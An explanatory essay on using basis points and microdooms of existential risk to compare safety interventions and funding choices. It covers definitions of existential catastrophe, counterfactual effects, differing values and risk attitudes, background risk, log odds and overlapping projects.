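# Can a common unit of existential risk reduction support comparisons between safety interventions?

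## What a basis point of existential risk is

A basis point of existential risk is a change of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, in the probability of an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Some funders and researchers who work on dangers from artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war use the unit to state how much good a project does. The term comes from finance, where a basis point is a change of the same size in an interest rate. A smaller unit, the microdoom, is a change of 1 in 1,000,000 in the probability of existential catastrophe.

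The unit is meant to help funders choose between projects that produce different things. Suppose a funder can pay for a team that works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model) or a team that works on AI legislation, but not both. The interpretability team will produce papers and software, while the legislative team will produce briefings, meetings and, if it succeeds, a law. Nobody knows how to compare the value of the papers with the value of the law.

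Funders make choices like this all the time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommended grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn. They include $276,000 for Timaeus Research, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks; $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute; $1,500,000 for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA; and $783,000 for a center that supports journalism about AI. Twelve evaluators drew up "marginal utility functions", curves that show how useful each further dollar would be to an applicant, and software combined the curves with Tallinn's weights for each evaluator. The panels arrived at very different sums, such as $46,000 and $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of that gap may come from the procedure, since money from one panel makes the next dollar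 from another less useful. Still, it is hard for one evaluator to check another's figure for "usefulness" unless both can say what quantity it measures, such as the probability of existential catastrophe.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding have also grown, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That money includes $160 million for a new organization that does alignment research and $10 million towards an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The funder also runs a program on AI policy in Washington.

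### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the basic idea in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). Existential risks are both global and "terminal", meaning that they threaten to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists the forms it could take: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, or an inescapable dystopia in which civilization survives in a form with little or no value.

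Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) explains why a definition based on human extinction alone would fail. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition would have to specify premature extinction. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a disaster if our successors are just as intelligent and sentient. And the definition would leave out cases that look about as bad, such as a permanent world dictatorship under which most future people live miserable lives, or a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

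A global catastrophe that leaves survivors is existential only if humanity can never recover from it, whatever the death toll. Bostrom's examples of "endurable" disasters include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. He also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. A bloodless takeover by a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe, while a pandemic that killed nine people in ten would not be if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. A project that prevents terrible but recoverable disasters scores basis points only for the chance that those disasters would lead to a permanent loss, so its score can be close to zero.

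There is some looseness in the word "potential". Greaves considers a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, humanity has lost nothing, because the good future remains possible. That seems wrong, and Greaves concludes that the definition should look at expected value, the average value of all the possible futures with each weighted by its probability. In the version Greaves favors, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

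E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of the outcome, p is the probability distribution that current evidence supports, and p_C is that distribution supposing C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the expected value that C would destroy, and the right side is a large fraction α of the expected value that extinction would destroy.

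Greaves suggests 90% for α, the share of the future's expected value that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe, and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. An event that would destroy 70% of that value counts if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Two people who set α differently could therefore agree on every fact about a project that prevents such events and still credit it with different numbers of basis points.

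### Absolute and relative reduction

A basis point measures absolute reduction, which is the old risk minus the new risk. A relative reduction is the share of the existing risk that a project removes. Suppose one project takes existential risk from 20% to 10%, and another, in a more dangerous world, takes it from 70% to 60%. Both achieve an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points, but the relative reduction is a half for the first project and a seventh for the second.

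Users of the unit prefer absolute reductions because they determine how much expected value a project adds. If a future without catastrophe is better than a future with one by an amount V, then cutting the probability of catastrophe by Δp adds Δp × V, whatever the initial risk. Both projects in the example add 0.1 × V. Advocates of the unit also hope that people who disagree about V can still compare projects by Δp. Calculating Δp from a relative reduction requires knowing the initial risk. A project that removes 1% of the risk cuts it by 20 basis points if the risk is 20%, and by 70 basis points if the risk is 70%.

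The figures for lives assume that about 8 billion people are alive and that the catastrophe kills all of them. The price in the last column only illustrates how the units convert, since estimates of the real price vary widely.

| Absolute reduction | Basis points | Microdooms | Expected present lives | Cost at $1 million per microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 8,000 | $1 million |
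| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 800,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 80 million | $10 billion |

The 800,000 lives are an expected value, not a count of identifiable people saved. A project that reduces extinction risk by one basis point lowers the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 10,000, and 8 billion divided by 10,000 is 800,000. The column leaves out everyone not yet born, who account for most of the value in many arguments for this kind of work. It also does not apply to a catastrophe such as a permanent dictatorship, which might kill very few people.

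The probabilities are judgments based on the available evidence. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the people who had to decide could not rule the outcome out. A figure in basis points is also a judgment that cannot be measured directly, and two well-informed people can give different figures for the same project.

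### Counterfactual and marginal effects

To find what a grant achieves, a funder has to compare the risk with the grant to the risk without it. This difference, the counterfactual effect, is not the same as the change in risk over time. If existential risk rises from 20% to 22% during a project but would have risen to 22.01% without it, the project reduced risk by one basis point.

Good news can also lower an estimate of risk without lowering the risk. If astronomers work out that a large asteroid will miss the Earth, their probability of a collision falls, but the asteroid was going to miss anyway. Greaves discusses the reverse case, in which a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent and the public later finds out. The discovery makes everyone's outlook much bleaker, but it seems odd to call it a catastrophe, since the takeover did the damage. Greaves proposes judging an event by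 what would follow from it and ignoring what it would be evidence for. The same rule suits basis points, so the astronomers get credit for reducing risk only if their finding leads someone to act differently, for instance by moving money from asteroids to a more serious threat.

A grant's effect also depends on what other funders would have done. If another funder would have paid for the project, the grant has mostly freed up that funder's money, and its effect is whatever results from the funder spending that money elsewhere. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for a fund that supports both policy and research, lists the "counterfactual likelihood of funding" among the things donors would otherwise have to investigate.

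The counterfactual effects of separate interventions do not always sum to their combined effect. Suppose a safety technique cuts risk by 10 basis points only if a law requires companies to use it, and the law is useless without the technique. Removing either one would lose the full reduction, so each has a counterfactual effect of 10 basis points, but together they still reduce risk by only 10. Adding up counterfactual effects can therefore overstate the total for a portfolio that contains both interpretability and policy.

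The marginal effect is the difference made by the next dollar or the next person. It is usually smaller than the average effect because the best opportunities tend to get money early. Suppose a field has spent $100 million and cut risk by 100 basis points. Its average cost is $1 million per basis point, but the next million might buy only a tenth of a basis point. A funder with new money to give should use the marginal figure. The marginal effect also changes as budgets grow. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety will have risen about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so an estimate of the marginal effect in 2024 may be a poor guide to the effect now. It could have fallen as the obvious projects got funded, or risen if there are now more capable teams to fund.

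### The micromort

The microdoom resembles an older unit for everyday risks, the micromort, which is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, introduced the micromort in a 1980 essay, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1989), he proposed the "microprobability", a one-in-a-million chance of anything, so that doctors could describe a small risk of blindness or amputation in the same way. A microdoom is a microprobability of existential catastrophe. The micromort is still in use, and Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* puts a marathon at seven micromorts.

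Howard wanted people to make consistent decisions about their own safety. In a thought experiment, he asked how much money a person would need to swallow a black pill that had a small probability of killing them. For a 25-year-old man who consumes $20,000 a year, he calculated a price of $2.43 per micromort, or $243 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, based on the man's life expectancy and attitude to risk. At the time, American motor traffic exposed people to about 270 micromorts a year, so the man should have been willing to pay up to about $656 a year to eliminate that risk.

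The fixed price holds only for small risks. Howard put the limit at around 1,000 micromorts, or 10 basis points. Beyond that, the man's price per micromort climbs because extra money adds less and less to his life, and he would not accept a 10.3% chance of death for any sum. A funder who pays a flat rate per microdoom assumes that the ten-thousandth microdoom is worth as much as the first. That is correct for a funder who cares only about expected value, but one with a different attitude to risk might disagree.

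A bigger difference is where the numbers come from. Howard could calculate 270 micromorts from the 53,041 deaths on American roads in 1966. No existential catastrophe has happened, so an estimate in microdooms has to come from models and judgment.

### Three jobs for one unit

People may want a common unit for different purposes. The least demanding is to rank safety projects so that the best one gets funded first. A funder may also want to know how many times better one project is than another, which matters when the better project costs more or has other drawbacks. The most ambitious purpose is to compare safety work with other causes, such as preventing malaria.

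These jobs require different degrees of accuracy. Suppose an evaluator credits a policy project with 2 basis points and an interpretability project with 0.5, at the same cost. If both estimates are ten times too high, the true figures are 0.2 and 0.05, and the policy project is still four times better. But if the evaluator overrates policy work tenfold and interpretability only twofold, the true figures are 0.2 and 0.25, and even the ranking is wrong. Ranking depends on whether the errors are similar across projects, and there is no obvious reason why they should be for projects this different.

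Errors matter more in comparisons with other causes, because an error shared by the safety estimates no longer cancels. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so it has to make such comparisons in some form. It would need to know the actual size of the risk reduction, judge how much averting an existential catastrophe matters, and have a way to compare that with benefits that health economists usually count in QALYs or DALYs, which measure years of life adjusted for illness or disability. At $1 million per microdoom, saving one present life in expectation costs $125. If the estimate used to calculate that figure is ten times too optimistic, the cost is $1,250.

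## How people who value the future differently could share the unit

People who want to reduce existential risk can disagree about how much is at stake. One may expect 10^20 people to live in the future if humanity survives, and another 10^40. If each values a safety project by the expected number of future lives it saves, their estimates for the same project will differ by a factor of 10^20.

The idea that people who value the future differently could still compare projects comes from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In 2023 a contributor named Nikola posted a rough estimate of how many microdooms an extra AI safety researcher averts. A reader replied that grant evaluators should use their intuitions about which research is most valuable instead of relying on expected value calculations. Nikola answered, in a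 comment collected in *All of Nikola's Comments + Replies*, that microdooms avoid some of the trouble with enormous numbers, because someone who expects 10^20 future people and someone who expects 10^40 can compare projects one to one if both count in microdooms.

### Why the value of the future cancels out

Let p be the probability of an existential catastrophe, S the value of the future if humanity avoids one, and C the value of the future if it does not. The expected value of the future is

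p × C + (1 − p) × S

A project that lowers the probability of catastrophe by d changes this to

(p − d) × C + (1 − p + d) × S

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the value of the project:

d × (S − C)

The bracket, S − C, is the same for every project, though it may be huge and impossible to agree on. It therefore cancels when someone divides one project's value by another's, leaving d₁/d₂.

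Suppose a funder could spend $100 million on either an interpretability team, which would lower existential risk by 1 microdoom, or a campaign for laws on screening orders of synthetic DNA, which would lower it by 4. Asha expects 10^20 future lives if humanity survives and none if it does not, so she calculates that the team would save 10^14 lives in expectation and the campaign 4 × 10^14. Ben expects 10^40 future lives, so his figures are 10^34 and 4 × 10^34. They disagree by a factor of 10^20 about what each project is worth, but both think the campaign is four times better. If the campaign cost $800 million instead, they would both prefer the team, because it would reduce risk twice as much per dollar.

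Neither of them needs to put a precise value on the future. Someone who thinks only that survival is much better than catastrophe can use the same ranking, so a funder could ask specialists to estimate d without first deciding how valuable the future is.

### What both people have to accept

Asha and Ben must mean the same thing by "existential catastrophe", including how much of the future's value an event must destroy to count. They must also agree on how long the dangerous period will last. Pablo, another contributor, replied to Nikola that microdooms measure total risk, so two people who disagree about that length may credit a project with numbers of microdooms that differ a hundredfold, even if they agree on how much it cuts risk over a given period.

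The project must also change only the probability of existential catastrophe, and real projects often do more. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, cites Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the same period. On those figures, only about one full-scale war in 50 would be existential, so a project that cut the chance of war by 50 basis points would cut existential risk by 1 basis point.

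An AI project, by comparison, cuts the chance of human extinction by 2 basis points and does nothing else. Asha and Ben will say that it is about twice as good as the nuclear project, since almost everything they value lies in the far future. But Clara cares only about people alive today. Full-scale nuclear war would kill about 5 billion people on average, according to an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez that Eli Lifland uses in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). To Clara, the nuclear project saves 25 million lives in expectation and the AI project 1.6 million. She agrees with Asha about every probability but values the nuclear project about 16 times as much as the AI project. Lifland also worries that people who do not care about future generations may put too much into preventing disasters that humanity would survive.

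Shulman and Thornley address the difference in values by considering global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, instead of existential catastrophes. They argue that the interests of the present generation alone justify much more government spending on preventing these catastrophes than there is now. They also think that a policy based on those interests would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on concern for the far future. If Shulman and Thornley are right, Clara and Asha could support much the same government program even though they could not rank its parts in basis points.

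The cancellation also requires every catastrophe to be equally bad. Other comments by Nikola suggest reasons to doubt that. If humans died out but other life on Earth survived, another species might eventually build a civilization, though Nikola guessed that this would preserve less than 10% of the value of a future with humans. Nikola also thought that some successors would be much worthier than others, and that an AI that seized control by force would probably be among the less worthy.

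People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be can rank the same projects differently. Suppose an AI project averts 10 microdooms and a biosecurity project averts 5. Asha thinks a future run by rogue AI would be worthless, so she rates the AI project twice as highly. Dev thinks such a future would have 60% of the value of one in which humanity survives, so preventing it saves only 40%. The AI project is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4 units to him, while the biosecurity project is still worth 5.

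Survival also has to be equally good whichever danger humanity escapes, which rules out projects that change how well the survivors live. It must also be better than catastrophe. For someone who thinks the future will contain more misery than happiness, S − C is negative and the project with the largest d is the worst one. Finally, everyone has to maximize expected value, which many people are reluctant to do when the chance of success is tiny.

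### Projects outside existential risk

The bracket matters again when the funder considers a project that does not work by reducing existential risk. Lifland cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that global health programs can save a life for $4,500. At that price, $100 million would save about 22,000 lives. The table adds malaria nets, at this price, to the two earlier projects.

| $100 million spent on | Clara (8 billion lives at stake) | Asha (10^20) | Ben (10^40) |
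|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability team, 1 microdoom | 8,000 | 10^14 | 10^34 |
| DNA screening campaign, 4 microdooms | 32,000 | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^34 |
| Malaria nets | 22,000 | 22,000 | 22,000 |

All three people think the campaign is four times better than the team. Clara ranks the nets between the campaign and the team. Asha and Ben rank the nets last, but they disagree by a factor of 10^20 about how far behind the nets are.

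Clara holds a person-affecting view, on which it is good to make people happy but not to create extra happy people. Gregory Lewis estimated the value of existential risk reduction on such a view in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so sudden extinction would have taken an average of 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion life years in all. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year, and supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk, or 1 microdoom. With ranges around the inputs, the average was about 1.3 microdooms, or 330,000 life years.

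The resulting cost was between $1,500 and $26,000 per life year, with a mean of $9,200. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The mean is probably higher because the benefits are very small in some runs of the model, which makes the cost per life year very high. Lewis concluded that risk reduction looked worse than the best global health programs but better than extra health spending in rich countries. Someone with Clara's values would therefore have reason to take risk reduction seriously, even under assumptions Lewis considered conservative about the risk and how easily money could reduce it.

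Timing also matters to Clara. One of Lewis's readers calculated that if the same $1 billion bought the same reduction ten years later, the cost per life year would rise to about $12,000, because the people who counted at the start would be older. A project that lowers risk in the 2060s is worth much less to Clara than one that lowers it by the same amount now. Asha would hardly care about the difference, so the two may disagree even about projects with the same number of microdooms.

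Laura Duffy's 2023 report for the research organization Rethink Priorities counts a few more generations, valuing human lives over the next 120 to 180 years and giving no weight to anyone later. Duffy modeled twelve hypothetical ways to spend $100 million on existential risk. The scenarios differ in the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that an effect is good, the size of a successful reduction, and how much harm the project does if it backfires. The expected reductions run from about 0.2 to 567 basis points per $1 billion, although Duffy calls the three most generous scenarios implausible. For comparison, the report also models malaria nets, campaigns to get hens out of cages, and two ways to improve the lives of farmed shrimp.

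For someone who maximizes expected value, a project has to reduce existential risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion (about $670 million per basis point) to be ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. Duffy chose a factor of ten because the estimates are too rough for smaller differences to mean much.

The figure of 1.5 basis points per $1 billion depends on whom Duffy chose to count. Duffy's results imply that a catastrophe would destroy about 1.2 trillion DALYs (years of healthy life). If the loss were instead Lewis's 247 billion life years, a project would need to reduce risk by nearly 8 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bed nets. Under Asha's values, almost any measurable reduction would meet that standard.

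People comparing risk projects with animal welfare campaigns can also disagree about how much animals matter. One of Duffy's middling risk projects averts 188 DALYs per $1,000. The hen campaigns avert the equivalent of 1,132 if hens matter as much as other work by Rethink Priorities suggests, and 73 if they matter much less. Two people could therefore agree on how many basis points of risk the project removes and how many human lives would be lost in a catastrophe, but still disagree about whether to fund the project or the campaigns.

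### Attitudes to risk

Duffy also tested what happens when people do not simply maximize expected value, and scenarios 4 and 9 show the effect well. In scenario 4, the project has an 81% chance of lowering existential risk, a 9% chance of raising it and a 10% chance of having no effect. In scenario 9, it has an 11% chance of lowering risk, a 9% chance of raising it and an 80% chance of having no effect, but its successes are so large that it averts 6.9 basis points per $1 billion on average, against 1.6 in scenario 4. The table gives approximate scores per $1,000, which are comparable only within a row.

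| Attitude | Scenario 4 | Scenario 9 | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected value | 188 | 806 | 19 |
| Gives extra weight to the worst states of the world | 25 | 130 | 20 |
| Gives extra weight to cases where the money achieves nothing or does harm | 2 | −500 | 20 |
| Gives extra weight to pessimistic estimates of the project's effect on risk | 130 | −400 | 16 |

Someone who is especially anxious to avoid terrible states of the world still prefers scenario 9 to scenario 4. If the only possible outcomes are survival and catastrophe, and catastrophe is worse, then a larger reduction in its probability is better, however much weight catastrophe gets. Projects therefore keep the same ranking by basis points, although the ratio between their values can change.

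The order changes for donors who worry about whether their own money makes a difference. At 1.6 basis points per $1 billion, a $100 million project has roughly a 1-in-60,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, whereas malaria nets are almost certain to help somebody. Donors who are even slightly averse to having no effect, or to doing harm, would rank the nets above both risk projects and scenario 9 below keeping the money.

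The exact scores for these donors may be unreliable. Scenarios 4, 6, 7 and 10 have the same chances of success and failure but increasingly large effects. On the logarithmic scale of Duffy's table, where each extra point means ten times as much value, they score 0.3, about 0, −1.2 and 2.6 under the same slight aversion. It is hard to see why the scores would fall below zero and then rise again, and the simulation may have had too few runs to measure such rare events well. It is clearer that long shots do badly, since scenarios 1, 2, 9 and 12, which all have an 80% chance of no effect, come out worse than nothing under both of Duffy's models of donors who care about the actual difference they make.

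Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) raise a serious objection to this kind of caution in *On the desire to make a difference*. They argue that it conflicts with benevolence, the desire for the world to be better. Suppose the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One project adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. A donor who hates making no difference may choose the first project. Yet both projects have an even chance of leaving the world at 10, and otherwise the first leaves it at 20 and the second at 21. Anyone who cared only about the state of the world would therefore choose the second.

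Greaves and colleagues do not call the cautious preference wrong, because people may have moral reasons other than benevolence. But their argument gives a funder who wants the world to be better a reason to ignore the third row of the table. The case against other forms of caution is weaker. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that aversion to risk and aversion to unknown probabilities can each be a good reason to divide money among several charities, whereas a simple ranking by basis points would send all of a small donation to the top charity.

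Aversion to bad states of the world can also overturn the ranking if survival might lead to something worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) models a charity that lowers the risk of extinction by 10 microdooms. Without the charity, extinction has a probability of 1 in 100, a long and happy future 1 in 100,000, and a long and miserable future 1 in 10 million. The remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. The happy future is worth 10^19 units and the miserable one −10^19. The charity raises the probability of each future without extinction in proportion to its initial probability. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, the charity adds about a billion units of expected value.

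A more cautious person could follow a rule from Buchak's work, which replaces the probability q of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a smaller weight, such as q^k, where k is greater than 1. With k = 1, the rule maximizes expected value. In Pettigrew's model, the charity becomes worse than doing nothing once k is above about 1.4. Someone with that k would value an even chance of 100 units or nothing at about 38 units for certain. This is not an extreme attitude, since Pettigrew expects most people to find it permissible to prefer just 30 units for certain to the same gamble. Asha and a cautious colleague could therefore agree on the value of every possible future and the effect of every project, but the colleague could still think that averting microdooms makes things worse. Pettigrew leaves open whether this result should change our view of extinction or count against the assumptions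 that lead to it.

### Disagreement about d

Even when all the conditions hold, people have to agree on d. In the original example, Asha and Ben both thought the interpretability team would avert 1 microdoom and the screening campaign would avert 4. If Ben thought the team would avert 8, he would prefer the team, even if he stopped believing in 10^40 future lives.

Estimates of d have varied widely. Lewis assumed in 2018 that $1 billion would avert about 1.3 microdooms. A reader of that estimate described a view that someone worried about AI could reasonably hold, in which AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and another $1 billion for safety research could remove a hundredth of that risk, or 1,000 microdooms. The reader was probably "not quite as optimistic". The scenarios that Duffy considered at least possible in 2023 ranged from about 15 to 720 microdooms per $1 billion.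 These were guesses about a much smaller field than today's. Lewis and the reader both counted the benefits to people already alive, but their values of d still differed by a factor of more than 700.

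## How background risk and time period change what a basis point is worth

Two people can agree on what a project does but credit it with different numbers of basis points because they disagree about the other dangers humanity faces. The difference can be large, as in an example from an online discussion of a proposed fund for projects that each cut existential risk by one basis point.

Suppose a biosecurity project eliminates a 1% risk that an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction. If humanity faces no other existential risk, the project raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain of 100 basis points. But suppose there is also a 99% chance that AI will cause extinction, whatever happens with pandemics. Without the project, humanity's chance of surviving both dangers is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%. With the project it is 1%, so the gain is only 1 basis point. A funder willing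 to pay $100 million per basis point would spend up to $10 billion on the project if pandemics were the only danger, but no more than $100 million if AI were that dangerous.

### Proportional gains

The chance of survival rises by the same proportion in both cases, since 1 ÷ 0.99 and 0.01 ÷ 0.0099 both equal about 1.0101. The reason is that the chance of surviving several independent risks is a product:

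S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Here s₁ is the chance of surviving pandemics, s₂ the chance of surviving AI, and so on. A project that raises s₁ by a proportion g raises S by the same proportion, whatever the other chances are. The absolute gain is g × S, which depends on all the chances.

An optimist and a pessimist about AI can therefore agree that the biosecurity project improves humanity's chances by about 1%. One person working alone gets the same ranking on either scale, because they have a single value of S and every project's absolute gain is its proportional gain times S. The choice of scale matters when several people pool their estimates, or when a funder has a fixed price per basis point.

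The project's expected value depends on its absolute gain rather than its proportional gain, so the pessimist has good reason to value it at a hundredth of what the optimist would pay. The two could agree on how to rank a list of biosecurity projects but still disagree about whether any of them is a better use of money than malaria nets.

The product formula also assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose a pandemic would kill everyone in 1% of cases and AI would do so in 99%. If the pandemic cases all fall among the AI cases, eliminating the pandemic risk gains nothing. If they are instead exactly the cases in which AI would not kill everyone, humanity never survives without the project and survives in 1% of cases with it, so the gain is the full 100 basis points. With the same two probabilities, the gain can be anything from 0 to 100 basis points, depending on how much the risks overlap.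 Real risks probably do overlap, since a major war could make both engineered pathogens and reckless AI development more likely.

A bigger limitation is that people often disagree about the size of the risk a project targets. Suppose AI is the only danger, and a safety project would remove a tenth of the risk from it. Someone who puts that risk at 10% thinks the project raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%. Someone who puts it at 90% thinks the chance rises from 10% to 19%. Their absolute gains are 100 and 900 basis points, a factor of 9 apart. Their proportional gains are 1.1% and 90%, a factor of 81 apart. Switching to proportional gains removes the disagreement caused by different estimates of background risk, but in this case it widens the disagreement caused by different estimates of the targeted risk.

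### Log odds

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, proposed a third scale. It measures progress, which Yudkowsky called "dignity", by the logarithm of the odds of survival. These odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, and each doubling of them is worth one bit. Yudkowsky's motive was partly emotional. If the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it leaves it close to zero, and people may see little point in trying. On the log-odds scale, that doubling still counts as about one bit of progress.

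The table compares the three scales for the biosecurity project, which eliminates an independent 1% risk.

| Chance of another catastrophe | Chance of survival | Absolute gain | Proportional gain | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% → 100% | 100 bp | 1.01% | infinite |
| 10% | 89.1% → 90% | 90 bp | 1.01% | 0.139 bits |
| 50% | 49.5% → 50% | 50 bp | 1.01% | 0.029 bits |
| 99% | 0.99% → 1% | 1 bp | 1.01% | 0.015 bits |

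Log odds narrow the disagreement about the AI safety project but do not remove the effect of background risk. The two people's gains are 0.17 bits and 1.08 bits, which still differ by a factor of about 6. A bit means doubling the chance of survival when catastrophe is nearly certain, and halving the remaining risk when survival is nearly certain.

Log odds are a suitable scale if a given amount of good work multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed amount. One bit doubles the odds, which raises a 1% chance of survival to 1.98%, a gain of 98 basis points, but raises a 50% chance to 67%, a gain of 1,667. Yudkowsky says this is why he worked hardest when the chance seemed to be around 50%. Log odds are misleading as a measure of value, because the two gains are equal in log odds even though the second adds 17 times as much expected value as the first.

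### Projects that overlap

If a law and a safety technique are useless without each other, a funder that gives full credit to both counts the same risk reduction twice. The same is true of projects that duplicate each other. Suppose a vaccine program and a DNA screening program would each eliminate the 1% pandemic risk on its own, and there is no other danger. Either program alone would reduce risk by 100 basis points, and so would both together. A funder that credits each in full would report a reduction of 200 basis points, twice the original risk. If each program would instead halve the risk, independently of the other, either alone would reduce it by 50 basis points and both together by 75.

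The funder could make the total correct by dividing the credit equally, but equal shares are a poor guide to what to fund next. If the vaccine program already exists, a screening program that duplicates it adds nothing, regardless of its share of the credit.

Projects that address different risks can have the opposite problem. Suppose AI and pandemics each have a 50% chance of causing extinction, so the chance of surviving both is 25%. Eliminating either risk raises it to 50%, a gain of 2,500 basis points. Eliminating both raises it to 100%, a gain of 7,500, which is more than the two separate gains combined. Proportional gains handle this case, because each project doubles the chance of survival and the two together quadruple it. But they do not help with the duplicated pandemic programs.

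People seem to find such choices hard. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In one of their examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, though it looks much less impressive. It makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2% (4% × 80%).

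Elga and colleagues conclude that showing decision makers one project at a time, with its risk reduction per dollar, may be a mistake. They suggest comparing whole budgets, each labeled with its effect on total risk. That would also deal with the duplicated programs, since a budget containing both would show a gain of 100 basis points.

The examples in the study involve enormous risks, and a reader objected that the effect is small at more plausible levels. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when humanity has at least a 90% chance of surviving each risk, and noted that Ord makes a similar point in an appendix to *The Precipice*. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small cut in the larger risk does only 10% more for overall survival than an equal cut in the smaller one. At 80% and 99%, the difference is 24%. Adding up small reductions is therefore roughly accurate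 for someone who thinks every risk is below 10%, but not for someone who thinks AI is 90% likely to destroy humanity.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between eliminating whole risks. *A critique of The Precipice* describes a comparison based on the ratio of probabilities, in which eliminating a 1-in-6 risk from AI is worth at least 17,000 times as much as eliminating a 1-in-100,000 risk from asteroids. If the risks are independent, the exact figure is the ratio of their odds, about 20,000. The two ratios differ more for risks of 90% and 10%, where the ratio of probabilities is 9 and the ratio of odds is 81.

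### This century's risk and later risk

A basis point could refer to risk this century or to cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the whole future considered. A project that lowers this century's risk by d lowers cumulative risk by d times the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe in all later centuries, given that it survives this one.

Ord guessed in 2020 that existential risk was about 1 in 6 over the following century and about 1 in 2 over all time. Those figures imply a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe after that century if none occurs during it, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 1/2. Cutting that century's risk by 1 basis point would therefore cut all-time risk by 0.6 basis points.

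Others expect the danger to last much longer. If each dangerous century carries a 20% risk, every extra one multiplies the cumulative reduction by 0.8. About 21 extra centuries make the reduction a hundred times smaller, which would produce the hundredfold disagreement Pablo described to Nikola.

The philosopher David Thorstad considers what happens if the danger never ends. The basic model in *High risk, low reward* (2023) assumes that every century has the same value and the same risk r, and that nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. The expected number of centuries ahead is then

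(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. At 0.1%, it can expect 999.

In this model a catastrophe is certain eventually, so cumulative risk is 100% and no project that acts only this century can reduce it. Such a project still has value because it gives humanity more time. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century itself and an average of (1 − r)/r more, for a total of 1/r. Cutting this century's risk by d makes survival more likely by d, which adds d/r expected centuries, or 0.0001/r for one basis point.

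| Risk in each later century | Time added by cutting this century's risk by 1 basis point |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 22 days |
| 1 in 100 | 1 year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 years |

Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk weakens the case for reducing it, contrary to what many people assume. If later centuries are very dangerous, humanity probably will not last long even if it survives this one. However, the r in d/r is the risk in later centuries, not in this one, so pessimism about the present lowers the value of a basis point only if the danger continues.

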